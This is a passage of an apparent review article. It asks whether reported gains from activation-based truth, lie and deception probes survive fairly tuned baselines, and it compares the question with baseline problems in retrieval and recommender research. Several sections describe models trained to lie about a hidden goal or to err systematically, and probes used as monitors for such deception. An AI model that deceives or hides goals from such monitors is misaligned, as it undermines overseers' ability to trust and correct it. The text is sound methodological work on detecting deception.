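# Do Reported Gains in Probe-Based Truth Detection Survive Fair Baseline Tuning?

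## Truth probes and what counts as a gain

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores how likely a statement is to be true. Activations, also called hidden states, are the vectors a model computes at each layer for each input token (a word or piece of a word). They might carry information about truth because language models learn by predicting the next words, and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that doing this well requires keeping some track of whether the preceding words were true. For example, text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to say that people once believed this, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

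Researchers use the same technique to build lie probes, which flag answers that contradict the model's beliefs, and deception probes, which also flag other misleading behavior, such as leaving a failed step out of a report.

Most papers that introduce a probe report a gain, which is the new method's score minus the score of the best baseline, or comparison method, in the same test. A gain can be large because the new method scores well, or because the baseline scores too low after somebody chose, implemented or tuned it poorly. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how researchers build probes, which settings they have to choose and how they score the results.

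### How to train a probe

Building a truth probe starts with a set of statements whose truth values are known. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries. They ran each statement through a model with fixed weights and stored the activation vector at one layer and one token. For LLaMA-2-13B, they used layer 15 and the full stop that ends the sentence. They found that location by patching, which meant copying activations from a true statement's run into a false statement's run, one position at a time, and measuring how much the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" changed.

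What remains is ordinary classification. Let $h_i$ be the activation vector of statement $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the mean of the training vectors to get $\tilde h_i$ and then compute

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top \tilde h_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

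where $w$ is the probe, a vector as long as the activation vector. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty picks the $w$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is large when the probe gives confident wrong answers. The last term is the penalty, which keeps the weights small. The penalty matters because a vector from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, while many truth datasets contain only one or two thousand statements, so many different $w$ can fit the training data perfectly. A person has to choose $\lambda$, because the fitting procedure does not set it.

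The difference-of-means probe needs no fitting procedure at all. It takes the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^- .$$

A toy example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose each activation vector had only two entries, and the training set held four statements.

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A: Paris is in France | true | (3, 2) |
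| B: Daugavpils is in Latvia | true | (−1, −2) |
| C: Paris is in Japan | false | (1, 2) |
| D: Daugavpils is in Peru | false | (−3, −2) |

Truth shifts a point by 2 along the first axis, and the fame of the city shifts it by 4 along each axis. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). The overall mean is zero, so centring changes nothing. Minimising the logistic loss for two values of $\lambda$ gives the other rows below. Each score is $w^\top h$.

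| Probe | $w$ | A (true) | B (true) | C (false) | D (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 0) | 6 | −2 | 2 | −6 |
| Logistic, $\lambda=0.1$ | (1.23, −1.08) | 1.54 | 0.92 | −0.92 | −1.54 |
| Logistic, $\lambda=10$ | (0.045, −0.004) | 0.13 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.13 |

The difference of means recovers the direction of truth exactly, yet it scores the false statement C above the true statement B, because fame also moves points along the first axis. Lightly penalised logistic regression tilts $w$ until the effect of fame cancels out, and both true statements score highest. Marks and Tegmark describe the same tilt in general terms and consider it a weakness if the aim is to find the direction that represents truth. When the test data come from the same source as the training data, they apply a correction that tilts the difference of means in the same way. The corrected direction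 is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the points around their own class means. They don't apply the correction to other datasets.

Heavily penalised logistic regression behaves like the difference of means. A strong penalty keeps $w$ near zero, where every statement gets a probability of about one half. From there, the loss falls fastest along $\mu^+-\mu^-$ if the classes are equal in size. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects how much the two methods differ.

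None of these scores measures how a probe would do on new statements, so researchers divide the data into training, validation and test sets. They fit $w$ on the training set, choose settings such as $\lambda$ or the layer on the validation set, and compute the final score on the test set, which should play no part in the first two steps. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, used a grouped split, which keeps all wordings of a question in the same set.

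### The main families and their settings

The usual baselines are logistic regression and difference of means, both linear probes on a single layer. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA, is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it for five epochs and did not tune any of these settings. Each time, they trained it on all topics but one and tested it on the topic left out.

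Multi-layer probes combine information from several layers of the model. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fits logistic probes at every layer and averages their scores with equal weights. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more complex probe, a small transformer that combines activations across both tokens and layers.

Some methods use contrast pairs instead of truth labels. A contrast pair is one question or statement written twice, once with each possible answer. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that gives the two versions opposite truth values. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

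The name of a family settles surprisingly little. Anyone who builds "a logistic regression probe" still has to choose:

- the penalty. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fixed its strength at $10^{-3}$ throughout;
- the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and got near-perfect results on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the same kind of statement with "not" in it, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this fault;
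- the token. The final full stop is one option. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instead ask the model that question after its answer and read the activations at its "Yes" or "No";
- the pooling, if the probe scores many tokens. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, score every token an agent writes and keep the maximum; averaging is the common alternative;
- the scaling. Poulis and colleagues only centre the vectors, while Jang and colleagues also give every entry the same spread;
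- the training data.

The last item can outweigh the rest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight published linear probes and concluded that they differed most in the statements and prompts used for training. Even with the data fixed, trying five penalties, three token positions and two kinds of scaling at each layer of a 32-layer model gives 960 versions of logistic regression. A paper that reports one of them as its baseline has chosen among them, even if it doesn't explain how.

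### Scoring a probe

The standard score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

In the toy example, the true statements, A and B, are the positives, and C and D are false, so there are four pairs of one true and one false statement. The difference of means ranks the statements A, C, B, D. A ranks above both false statements, while B ranks above D but below C, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression with $\lambda=0.1$ orders all four pairs correctly and scores 1, but with $\lambda=10$ it scores only 0.75. A paper that compared a new method with the $\lambda=10$ version could report a gain of 0.25 over logistic regression that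 came entirely from a bad choice of $\lambda$.

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes well but scores false statements above true ones, as the early-layer probes do on statements containing "not".

Accuracy, the share of examples classified correctly, depends on the threshold as well as on how the method ranks the examples. The toy difference-of-means probe has an accuracy of 50% when everything scoring above 0 is called true. Raising the threshold to 4 increases its accuracy to 75% without changing the scores. Two methods can therefore differ in accuracy because their thresholds were chosen differently. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the probes and the best possible threshold for each competing method. This favours the competing methods, so it cannot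 explain the probes' lead, but the reverse arrangement would be a serious problem.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of positive and negative examples. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false claims in agents' reports on 37 positive and 295 negative runs. A detector that always output "no false claim" would be 89% accurate on these runs.

For monitoring a deployed system, the share of positives caught at a fixed false-positive rate is more useful than AUROC, because every false alarm takes up somebody's time. The two measures can differ greatly. The probe of Zhang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless turns raised an alarm, it caught 18.9% of the positive runs (7 of 37). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so a few harmless examples with very high scores barely lower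 it, but they sharply reduce the share of positives caught at the strictest thresholds.

Unlike AUROC, recall at a fixed false-positive rate also depends on setting the threshold correctly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrated the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure was 73.2%.

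### Four claims that papers call a gain

The simplest claim is that a new probe beats an older one. Guo and colleagues report the highest AUROC among the compared methods in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. For such a claim, the older probe should be trained on the same data and tuned with equal care. Ideally, the new probe should also be compared with a version that differs from it in only one respect. Guo and colleagues also made this kind of comparison. They kept the layer scores fixed and replaced their equal weights with fitted ones, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.72 points on a scale of 100. The improvement over a single layer therefore came from reading more layers, and fitting the weights made little difference. Similarly, a new probe that comes with a new training set should be compared with the old probe retrained on that set.

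Another claim is that a probe beats what anyone could learn without activations. Testing this requires a text-only baseline, which is a classifier given only the text, and a prompted baseline, which is a language model asked whether the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell used both. With the 2022 model OPT-6.7b, probes on the best of five layers averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 54% for a classifier on text representations from BERT, an older language model, and 54% for OPT-6.7b's own answers after a few worked examples. The margin is wide, but OPT-6.7b could hardly do the task when prompted, so that baseline was easy to beat.

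A probe's measured gain depends on how strong the text baseline is. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a confidence probe on the smaller of two models scored 0.814. Gradient-boosted decision trees on text features scored 0.778, a difference of 0.035 with an interval from 0.032 to 0.039. Logistic regression on the same features scored 0.755. If that had been the only text baseline, the gain would have been about 0.059.

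Some tests are designed so that the text doesn't reveal whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. The denial is a lie for one model and honest for the other, so their visible answers don't distinguish them. A text-only classifier should score about 0.5 on this test. If it scores higher, something in the transcripts reveals the label.

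For methods without labels, the claim is instead that they come close to methods with labels. In tests by Burns and colleagues, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels, so it closed about a quarter of the gap between the two. The labelled probe on the same activations is the ceiling for this comparison, which also needs a floor, and chance is not always the right one. An unlabelled method finds a line through activation space but doesn't determine which end means "true", so researchers usually use a few labels to decide. Mallen and colleagues therefore included probes with random weights and used labels to orient them in the same way, since earlier work had found that some random probes reach a high AUROC by that step alone.

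The last claim is that a probe transfers, meaning it keeps working on data unlike its training data. The toy example shows why testing transfer can reverse a ranking of methods. In a new set of statements, fame plays no part and some other property moves points along the second axis, with true statements at (1, 2) and (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The difference of means scores 1 on this set. Logistic regression with $\lambda=0.1$, which won on the old data, scores 0.75 because the tilt that cancelled fame makes the probe sensitive to the new property.

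To support a claim of transfer, a paper needs to report the older probes' scores on the same new data and the score of a probe trained on that data. Jang and colleagues trained a probe while asking models "Is the proposed answer correct?" and got an AUROC of 0.815. When they changed "correct" to "incorrect", the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650. A probe fitted under the new question reached 0.805, so the models still represented the answer, but the old probe's direction no longer matched that representation. Without this third score, the drop could equally have meant that the models no longer represented the answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) sets a similar ceiling for each of its test sets by training a new logistic probe on one half and scoring it on the other.

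Transfer is also the main check on whether a probe has learned truth or a confounder, a property that correlates with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that had no truth value. These probes did well on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where true sentences are also the probable ones, but did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable.

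### What the answer is for

Much of the interest in truth probes comes from a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge: learning what a model knows when it may have reasons to answer otherwise and nobody can check the answer. Mallen and colleagues built a small version of it. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". They then trained probes only on Alice's easier questions and tested them on Bob's harder ones, and reported the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

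$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, recovering 75% of the gap between them. In this setting a probe has to both beat the model's own answers and transfer, so a paper that shows only an advantage over older probes on familiar data has not addressed this requirement.

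How large a gain needs to be depends on how the probe is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, in which lie detectors are one of several auditing tools and a moderate signal is enough, from a strong hope, in which the detectors support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. An error of a few hundredths in a baseline hardly matters to an auditor who wants one more source of hints, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether activations contain anything that a text-based method that takes less compute would miss.

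A probe can be useful even if it gains little or nothing over the baseline. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe no more accurate than the model's answers can still help if it errs on different questions. A head-to-head comparison cannot detect this, so the test is to add the probe's score to the baseline and see whether the combination beats the baseline alone. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, adding the confidence probe's score to the text baseline raised AUROC by 0.037.

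## Weak baselines in retrieval and recommender research

Two older fields, information retrieval (the study of search engines) and recommender systems (which suggest films, songs or products to users), show how large the error from a weak baseline can be. Researchers in both fields have tested new methods on the same public datasets for many years, so others can compare scores across papers or rerun an old baseline more carefully. That is harder with truth probes, because several of the studies described above used their own test data.

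### Fourteen years of results on one search benchmark

Armstrong and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, reviewed ten years of published results on a standard search task. Many papers had reported improvements, but these did not accumulate. One main reason was that researchers had compared their methods with weak baselines.

In 2018 Jimmy Lin, a retrieval researcher, argued in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that the problem had returned with neural networks. He cited two recent papers whose neural models beat their baselines but scored no better than a well-tuned keyword method. Two papers don't establish a trend, so Lin and others examined the literature systematically in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019). They collected every paper they could find from 2005 to 2018 with results on Robust04, a test collection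 from the 2004 round of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. Robust04 has 249 queries with human judgments of which documents are relevant.

The usual score on Robust04 is average precision. For one query, it is the average of the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears. If a query has two relevant documents and a system puts them at ranks 1 and 4, the precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the average precision is 0.75. The system's overall score is the mean over all queries.

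Yang and colleagues examined 130 papers, 109 of which gave usable scores. For each of the 109, they compared the best result and the best baseline with three fixed scores: the median system's in 2004 (0.258), the best system's in 2004 (0.333), and that of RM3 with its default settings. RM3 is a method from 2004 that runs a keyword search, adds words from the top documents to the query and searches again.

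In 36 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median system of 2004, and in 25 papers (23%), even the best result was below that median. The best results of 65 papers (60%) were below untuned RM3, and only six papers beat the best system of 2004. The highest score in the collection, 0.3686, was from 2009. Of the 18 neural papers, eight had baselines below the median, and 12 had best results below untuned RM3.

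Some of the 109 papers were about speed or a new framework and did not aim for the highest score, so the 60% figure overstates the share of papers with empty claims. This kind of check is still useful because anyone with a list of published scores for a dataset can see whether a paper's baseline is too weak, without running new experiments.

### When a gain adds to a strong baseline

A low baseline doesn't prove that the gain over it is false. An idea that adds 0.02 to a weak system might also add 0.02 to a strong one, in which case retrieval researchers call the gain additive. If $s(B)$ is the score of baseline $B$ and $s(B+A)$ is its score after adding method $A$, the gain is

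$$g(A \mid B) = s(B+A) - s(B),$$

and additivity means that $g(A \mid B)$ stays about the same when a stronger baseline replaces $B$.

The gains from two methods often can't be added together because both methods exploit the same information. Suppose a query about cars has ten relevant documents. A plain keyword search finds six but misses the other four because they only use the word "automobile". Query expansion, the technique behind RM3, finds all four, while a neural model that matches related words finds three of them. The neural model therefore adds three documents to the results of plain keyword search but none to those of query expansion.

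Yang and colleagues tested this with five neural models. Each model gave a new score to the documents that a tuned RM3 system had retrieved, and the final ranking used a weighted average of the two scores:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{score}_{\text{neural}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{score}_{\text{RM3}}.$$

They chose $\alpha$ on separate validation queries, so a useless neural model could receive a weight of zero. These are the results with five-fold cross-validation:

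| System | Average precision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned RM3 | 0.3033 | |
| + CDSSM | 0.2995 | −0.0038 |
| + DSSM | 0.3026 | −0.0007 |
| + KNRM | 0.3036 | +0.0003 |
| + DUET | 0.3051 | +0.0018 |
| + DRMM | 0.3152 | +0.0119 |

Only DRMM's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0032), and it remained so after a correction for testing several models. The original DRMM paper reported a gain of 0.024 over plain keyword search, from 0.255 to 0.279. That baseline was close to the 2004 median. On the stronger baseline, about half of the gain remained. This fraction is rough because the two experiments used different implementations, but it shows that a gain over a weak baseline can be partly real.

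The tuned RM3 system also scored higher than the neural models in both papers that Lin had criticised. On the same data splits, RM3 reached 0.2987 compared with 0.2971 for the neural model in one paper, and 0.3033 compared with 0.272 in the other.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on additivity. Yang and colleagues mention one later study that confirmed Armstrong and colleagues' finding and another, on diversifying search results, in which gains did add up after better tuning. Additivity therefore has to be tested case by case. For truth probes, the matching experiment is to add a probe's score to a text-only baseline, as in the previous section. A weak text baseline would inflate that result too.

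### An old method on MovieLens

Yang and colleagues mostly compared numbers that others had published. In recommender research, several groups went back and tuned the old baselines again.

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, studied MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings. Each method is trained on 90% of the ratings, predicts the rest, and is scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. A standard baseline is matrix factorisation, which learns one vector for each user and one for each film and predicts a rating from their dot product. Over five years, researchers at major conferences had presented a series of new methods that beat it by a wide margin.

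The published scores already gave reason to doubt the baselines. Two of the entries, RSVD at 0.8256 and Biased MF at 0.803, are essentially the same method. A third, ALS-WR, fits the same model with a different algorithm and scored 0.7830. Bayesian matrix factorisation had given the best results of any way of fitting this model in an earlier competition, but here it was near the bottom at 0.8197. Differences this large between near-identical methods had to come mostly from how people had run them. Readers can make the same check for truth probes whenever two papers report logistic regression on the same model and dataset.

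When Rendle and colleagues ran the Bayesian version themselves, with longer vectors and more sampling steps, its error fell from 0.8197 to 0.7633. The best new method, MRMA, had a published error of 0.7634. The rerun eliminated MRMA's apparent gain of 0.0563 over this baseline, although a difference of 0.0001 is too small to show that the old method was better.

They then added information that researchers had been using for about a decade, such as the date of each rating and the list of films each user had rated. The error fell to 0.7485, which is 0.0149 below MRMA's. For comparison, the published record on this benchmark had fallen by 0.0181 between 2013 and 2017. The lists included films from the test set, though without their ratings, and leaving those films out made the results slightly worse. This doesn't affect the figure of 0.7633, because plain matrix factorisation doesn't use the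 lists.

The Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction competition that ran until 2009, shows how long it can take to get good results from a simple method. On one of its test sets, an early entrant got an RMSE of 0.9094 from basic matrix factorisation, and others eventually reached 0.8985 by running the same kind of model better. That improvement of 0.0109 is about as large as the leading teams' progress between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes, when the best RMSE fell from 0.8712 to 0.8616 with large combinations of models.

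Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to incentives. Netflix contestants benefited from a lower error however they achieved it, so they kept improving old methods. Academic researchers get little credit for improving a known method's score. Rendle and colleagues consider MovieLens 10M a relatively good case, since many groups used the same data and protocol, and they expect baselines to be less reliable in one-off evaluations. Such evaluations are common in work on truth probes.

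### Twelve neural recommenders against simple methods

The MovieLens study concerned one benchmark. To avoid hand-picking papers, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, searched the proceedings of six conferences from 2015 to 2018. They found 26 papers that proposed a neural method for producing ranked lists of recommendations. They could obtain working code and data for 12 of these, sometimes after writing to the authors.

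The study ran each neural method on its original datasets, with the original measures, and added a fixed set of baselines. The simplest baseline recommends the most popular items to everyone. Nearest-neighbour methods recommend items similar to those a user already likes, or items liked by similar users. The set also included random walks on a graph of users and items, matrix factorisation and linear models. An automatic search tried 50 configurations of each baseline, the first 15 at random, and chose the best on validation data. The study fitted about 41,000 models in total.

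Simple methods such as nearest neighbours outperformed eight of the 12 neural methods. With matrix factorisation and linear models included, the number rose to 11. The exception was Mult-VAE, which was clearly better than every baseline on one dataset.

None of the 11 methods counted as outperformed was consistently better than existing methods, though their papers had claimed a general advance. Two of them, CDL and CVAE, lost to simple methods on three of their four datasets but won on the fourth, a small one with very little data per user.

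Some of the original baselines were weak because researchers had copied settings from earlier papers that used other datasets. Others were weak because researchers had given every method vectors of the same length, such as 64, which holds back any method that needs longer ones. Long training times probably contributed too. NeuMF, a popular neural method, took four hours to train on a dataset of a million ratings, whereas a linear model took four minutes.

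Later papers can also reuse a weak baseline. The CVAE paper reported that CVAE beat CDL, and the replication confirmed this. But CDL lost to simple methods on most of the datasets, so beating it meant little. NeuMF became a baseline for most later neural recommenders even though older methods could match or beat it. A truth-probe paper that compares its method only with the previous year's probes may also be relying on a weak baseline.

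In another case, a method called CMN scored far above the personalised baselines on one dataset, but recommending the most popular items to everyone scored higher still. CMN had done well there because it tended to favour popular items. Without the crude popularity baseline, the result would have looked like evidence that CMN had learned users' tastes.

### A replication with a weak baseline of its own

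Fifty configurations per baseline were not enough for at least one method in the study by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-tuned iALS, a version of matrix factorisation from 2008 for data such as clicks and purchases, by hand in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had reported a hit rate of 0.711 for iALS on MovieLens 1M, and another group had reproduced that number. The re-tuning raised it to 0.730, the same as the published score of NeuMF.

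Similar improvements appeared on three other datasets. The table shows them alongside the 2019 MovieLens 10M result. The hit rate is the share of users whose one held-out item appears among the top ten recommendations. Recall is roughly the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20.

| Dataset and measure | Old method | Earlier score | After careful tuning | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
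| MovieLens 10M, RMSE (lower is better) | Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 | MRMA: 0.7634 |
| MovieLens 1M, hit rate | iALS | 0.711 | 0.730 | NeuMF: 0.730 |
| Pinterest, hit rate | iALS | 0.876 | 0.892 | NeuMF: 0.877 |
| MovieLens 20M, recall | iALS | 0.360 | 0.395 | Mult-VAE: 0.395 |
| Million Song Data, recall | iALS | 0.211 | 0.309 | Mult-VAE: 0.266 |

Mult-VAE was the only neural method that came out ahead in the 2021 replication. It matches the better-tuned iALS on MovieLens 20M and is clearly behind it on the Million Song Data. Some newer methods still score higher than iALS on MovieLens 20M, including RecVAE, a successor of Mult-VAE with a published recall of 0.414. On the Million Song Data, however, RecVAE's recall of 0.276 is also below the new iALS score.

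Part of the improvement came from much longer vectors, with 2,048 entries on MovieLens 20M and 8,192 on the Million Song Data, but other settings mattered more. With only 64 entries on MovieLens 20M, the re-tuned iALS already beat its earlier published results because it used better values for the penalty and for the weight on items a user had not interacted with. These values were chosen step by step, by plotting the effect of each setting and widening the search range when the best value was at its edge.

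Results also depend on who does the tuning. Yehuda Koren, a co-author of the paper, had helped invent iALS. The paper notes that most of the best scores in its comparison came from the inventors of the respective methods, which suggests that knowing a method well helps considerably. iALS therefore had an advantage, since nobody retuned the newer methods with the same care. The paper acknowledges that their scores might improve too.

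### Why significance tests and shared code did not help

Many of these papers followed accepted good practice. They reported standard deviations, searched over settings and used public data. To see why this wasn't enough, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the scores that the new method and the baseline would get with the best settings. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the amounts by which imperfect tuning lowers each score, and let $\varepsilon$ be random variation between runs or data splits. Then

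$$\text{reported gain} = (s_A - s_B) + (d_B - d_A) + \varepsilon .$$

A significance test checks whether $\varepsilon$ alone could explain the reported gain. More runs shrink the average $\varepsilon$ but leave $d_B$ unchanged, because every run uses the same poor settings. The paper that introduced MRMA reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorisation. The careful re-run reduced that method's published error by 0.0564, about 140 times the standard deviation. Rendle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a significance test measures the variance within one setup and cannot detect that the setup is bad.

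Shared code has a similar limit, because rerunning it reproduces the same settings and therefore the same shortfall. Several groups had independently obtained poor scores for iALS, one of them in a paper about reproducibility. Their agreement made the scores look trustworthy, although all of them had missed the better settings. Authors also often release only their own method, without the baselines or the scripts that tuned them, so the shared code doesn't cover the comparison.

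Searching over settings helps only if the search includes good ones. The range may stop too early, as it did for vector length. Experienced users also make some choices without thinking, such as centring the data, shuffling it or stopping training early, so these choices never enter the search. For truth probes, the equivalent choices are how to scale the activations and which token to use. A paper can report tuning the penalty of a logistic probe and still leave that baseline at a poor token position.

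### Objections to the replications

The replications may also be biased, because they reduce $d_B$ in the equation above by tuning the baselines but usually leave $d_A$ alone. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues kept the neural methods at their published settings in all but one case. They considered this appropriate because they used the same datasets and procedures as the original authors, who had presumably chosen those settings with care.

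That defence is only partly convincing, because an author who has beaten a weak baseline has little reason to keep tuning. Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, accept this and conclude that the published settings are probably not the best. They argue that a replication can show that the original experiment gave no good reason to believe the new method beats the baselines, but not that the method is incapable of beating them. They place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the method.

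*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) includes a comparison in which both methods were tuned. The newer method, DGCF, models the different purposes a user may have. With the released settings, its recall on the Gowalla dataset was 0.133, far below the published 0.179. With settings that another group had found by a systematic search, its recall rose to 0.173, but a tuned random-walk method still scored higher, at 0.183.

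If a study compares one new method against 18 baselines and reports that at least one baseline did better, chance favours the baselines, because the best of 18 noisy scores tends to be too high. This matters when the differences are small, but it can't explain cases in which most of the baselines win by a wide margin.

Finally, some neural gains were real. DRMM improved a strong baseline, and models built on pretrained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, later improved document search much more. In *CEDR* (2019), MacAvaney and colleagues reported that one such model scored 0.5381 on Robust04 in NDCG, a measure that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. DRMM on top of tuned RM3 had reached 0.4718. According to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, Lin later recognised the progress that transformers had brought to some document-search tasks, but still observed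 that many papers compared neural rankers only with weak baselines. Comparison with strong baselines makes it possible to tell which gains are real.

### Recommender studies from 2025 and 2026

The warnings were well known by 2021, but later studies found the same problems. Shehzad and colleagues examined DGCF and four other recent methods that try to infer what a user wants at the moment. They had started with 13 papers from leading conferences and journals but could run the code of only five. When they tried 35 to 50 configurations per baseline, at least one traditional method consistently outperformed each of the five. In one of the five original papers, every model had its vector length fixed at 64 "for a fair comparison".

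Benigni and colleagues examined four recommenders based on diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. All four appeared at SIGIR, a leading retrieval conference, in 2023 and 2024. They tuned 18 baselines with 50 configurations each and ran the diffusion models ten times. On a dataset of Amazon book ratings, the best variant of DiffRec, the earliest of the four, had a published NDCG of 0.0565, while a nearest-neighbour method at least 25 years old reached 0.0743. The basic version of DiffRec scored 0.0451.

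This was one of the clearest defeats, and many of the baselines lost too. Results on other datasets were closer. On Yelp reviews, DiffRec was about as good as the nearest-neighbour method, though some other baselines were better. The published score of a later model, GiffCF, was higher than every baseline on MovieLens 1M, but the ten new runs averaged well below that score. The GiffCF paper also states that settings were chosen on the test data, which is a separate problem from weak baselines.

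The weak comparisons had again spread from paper to paper. Two of the papers on later diffusion models used DiffRec as a baseline, and none of the three papers gave enough detail to show that its other baselines were properly tuned. Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) expanded the study to nine diffusion algorithms and reached the same conclusion. They could fully reproduce only 25% of the reported results, and well-tuned simpler methods consistently exceeded the scores in the original papers.

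These studies are not independent of the 2021 replication, because Ferrari Dacrema took part in all of them and Jannach in most. They also share a method and many baselines. The two papers by Rendle and colleagues came from a different group and reach similar conclusions. In *Eval4DiRec*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also see a lack of fair comparisons between diffusion recommenders, but they are more optimistic about the models' potential. They have built a framework that runs 14 of them under the same conditions.

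Replication has become a normal part of recommender research. RecSys, the field's main specialist conference, has a track for it, and *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) reviews the 51 papers the track accepted from 2020 to 2025. The review concludes that this work has made experiments more transparent and better documented, but that most of it follows established experimental practices and seldom challenges them.

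## Test-set tuning and data leakage in metric learning and recommendation

The replications in the previous section mostly dealt with baselines that scored too low. Leakage, where information about the test labels influences how the new method is trained or selected, can also inflate a gain. A common form is test-set feedback, which means using the test score to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Metric learning, a branch of computer vision, had both test-set feedback and weak baselines, and a 2020 study repeated the field's main comparisons without either.

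### Metric learning and its losses

Metric learning trains a neural network to turn each image into a vector, so that images of the same class end up close together and images of different classes far apart. An image search can then return the pictures whose vectors are nearest to the query's. The usual benchmarks are CUB200 (11,788 photos of 200 kinds of bird), Cars196 (16,185 photos of 196 kinds of car) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (about 120,000 photos of 22,634 products). Researchers train on half the classes and test on the other half, so the network has to group images from classes it has never seen. Precision at 1, the most common score, is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

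Most papers in the field propose a new loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. Two old losses serve as baselines. The contrastive loss, from 2006, compares a pair of images of the same class, at distance $d_p$, with a pair of different classes, at distance $d_n$:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = [d_p - m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}} - d_n]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the two $m$ are thresholds that somebody has to choose. The triplet loss takes one image, a second of the same class at distance $d_{ap}$, and a third of another class at distance $d_{an}$:

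$$L_{\text{triplet}} = [d_{ap} - d_{an} + m]_+ .$$

It reaches zero once the image of the other class is farther away than the matching image by at least the margin $m$.

### How the published gains arose

Many papers reported that their new loss improved on the contrastive loss by more than 100% and on the triplet loss by nearly 50%. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) investigated the source of these numbers.

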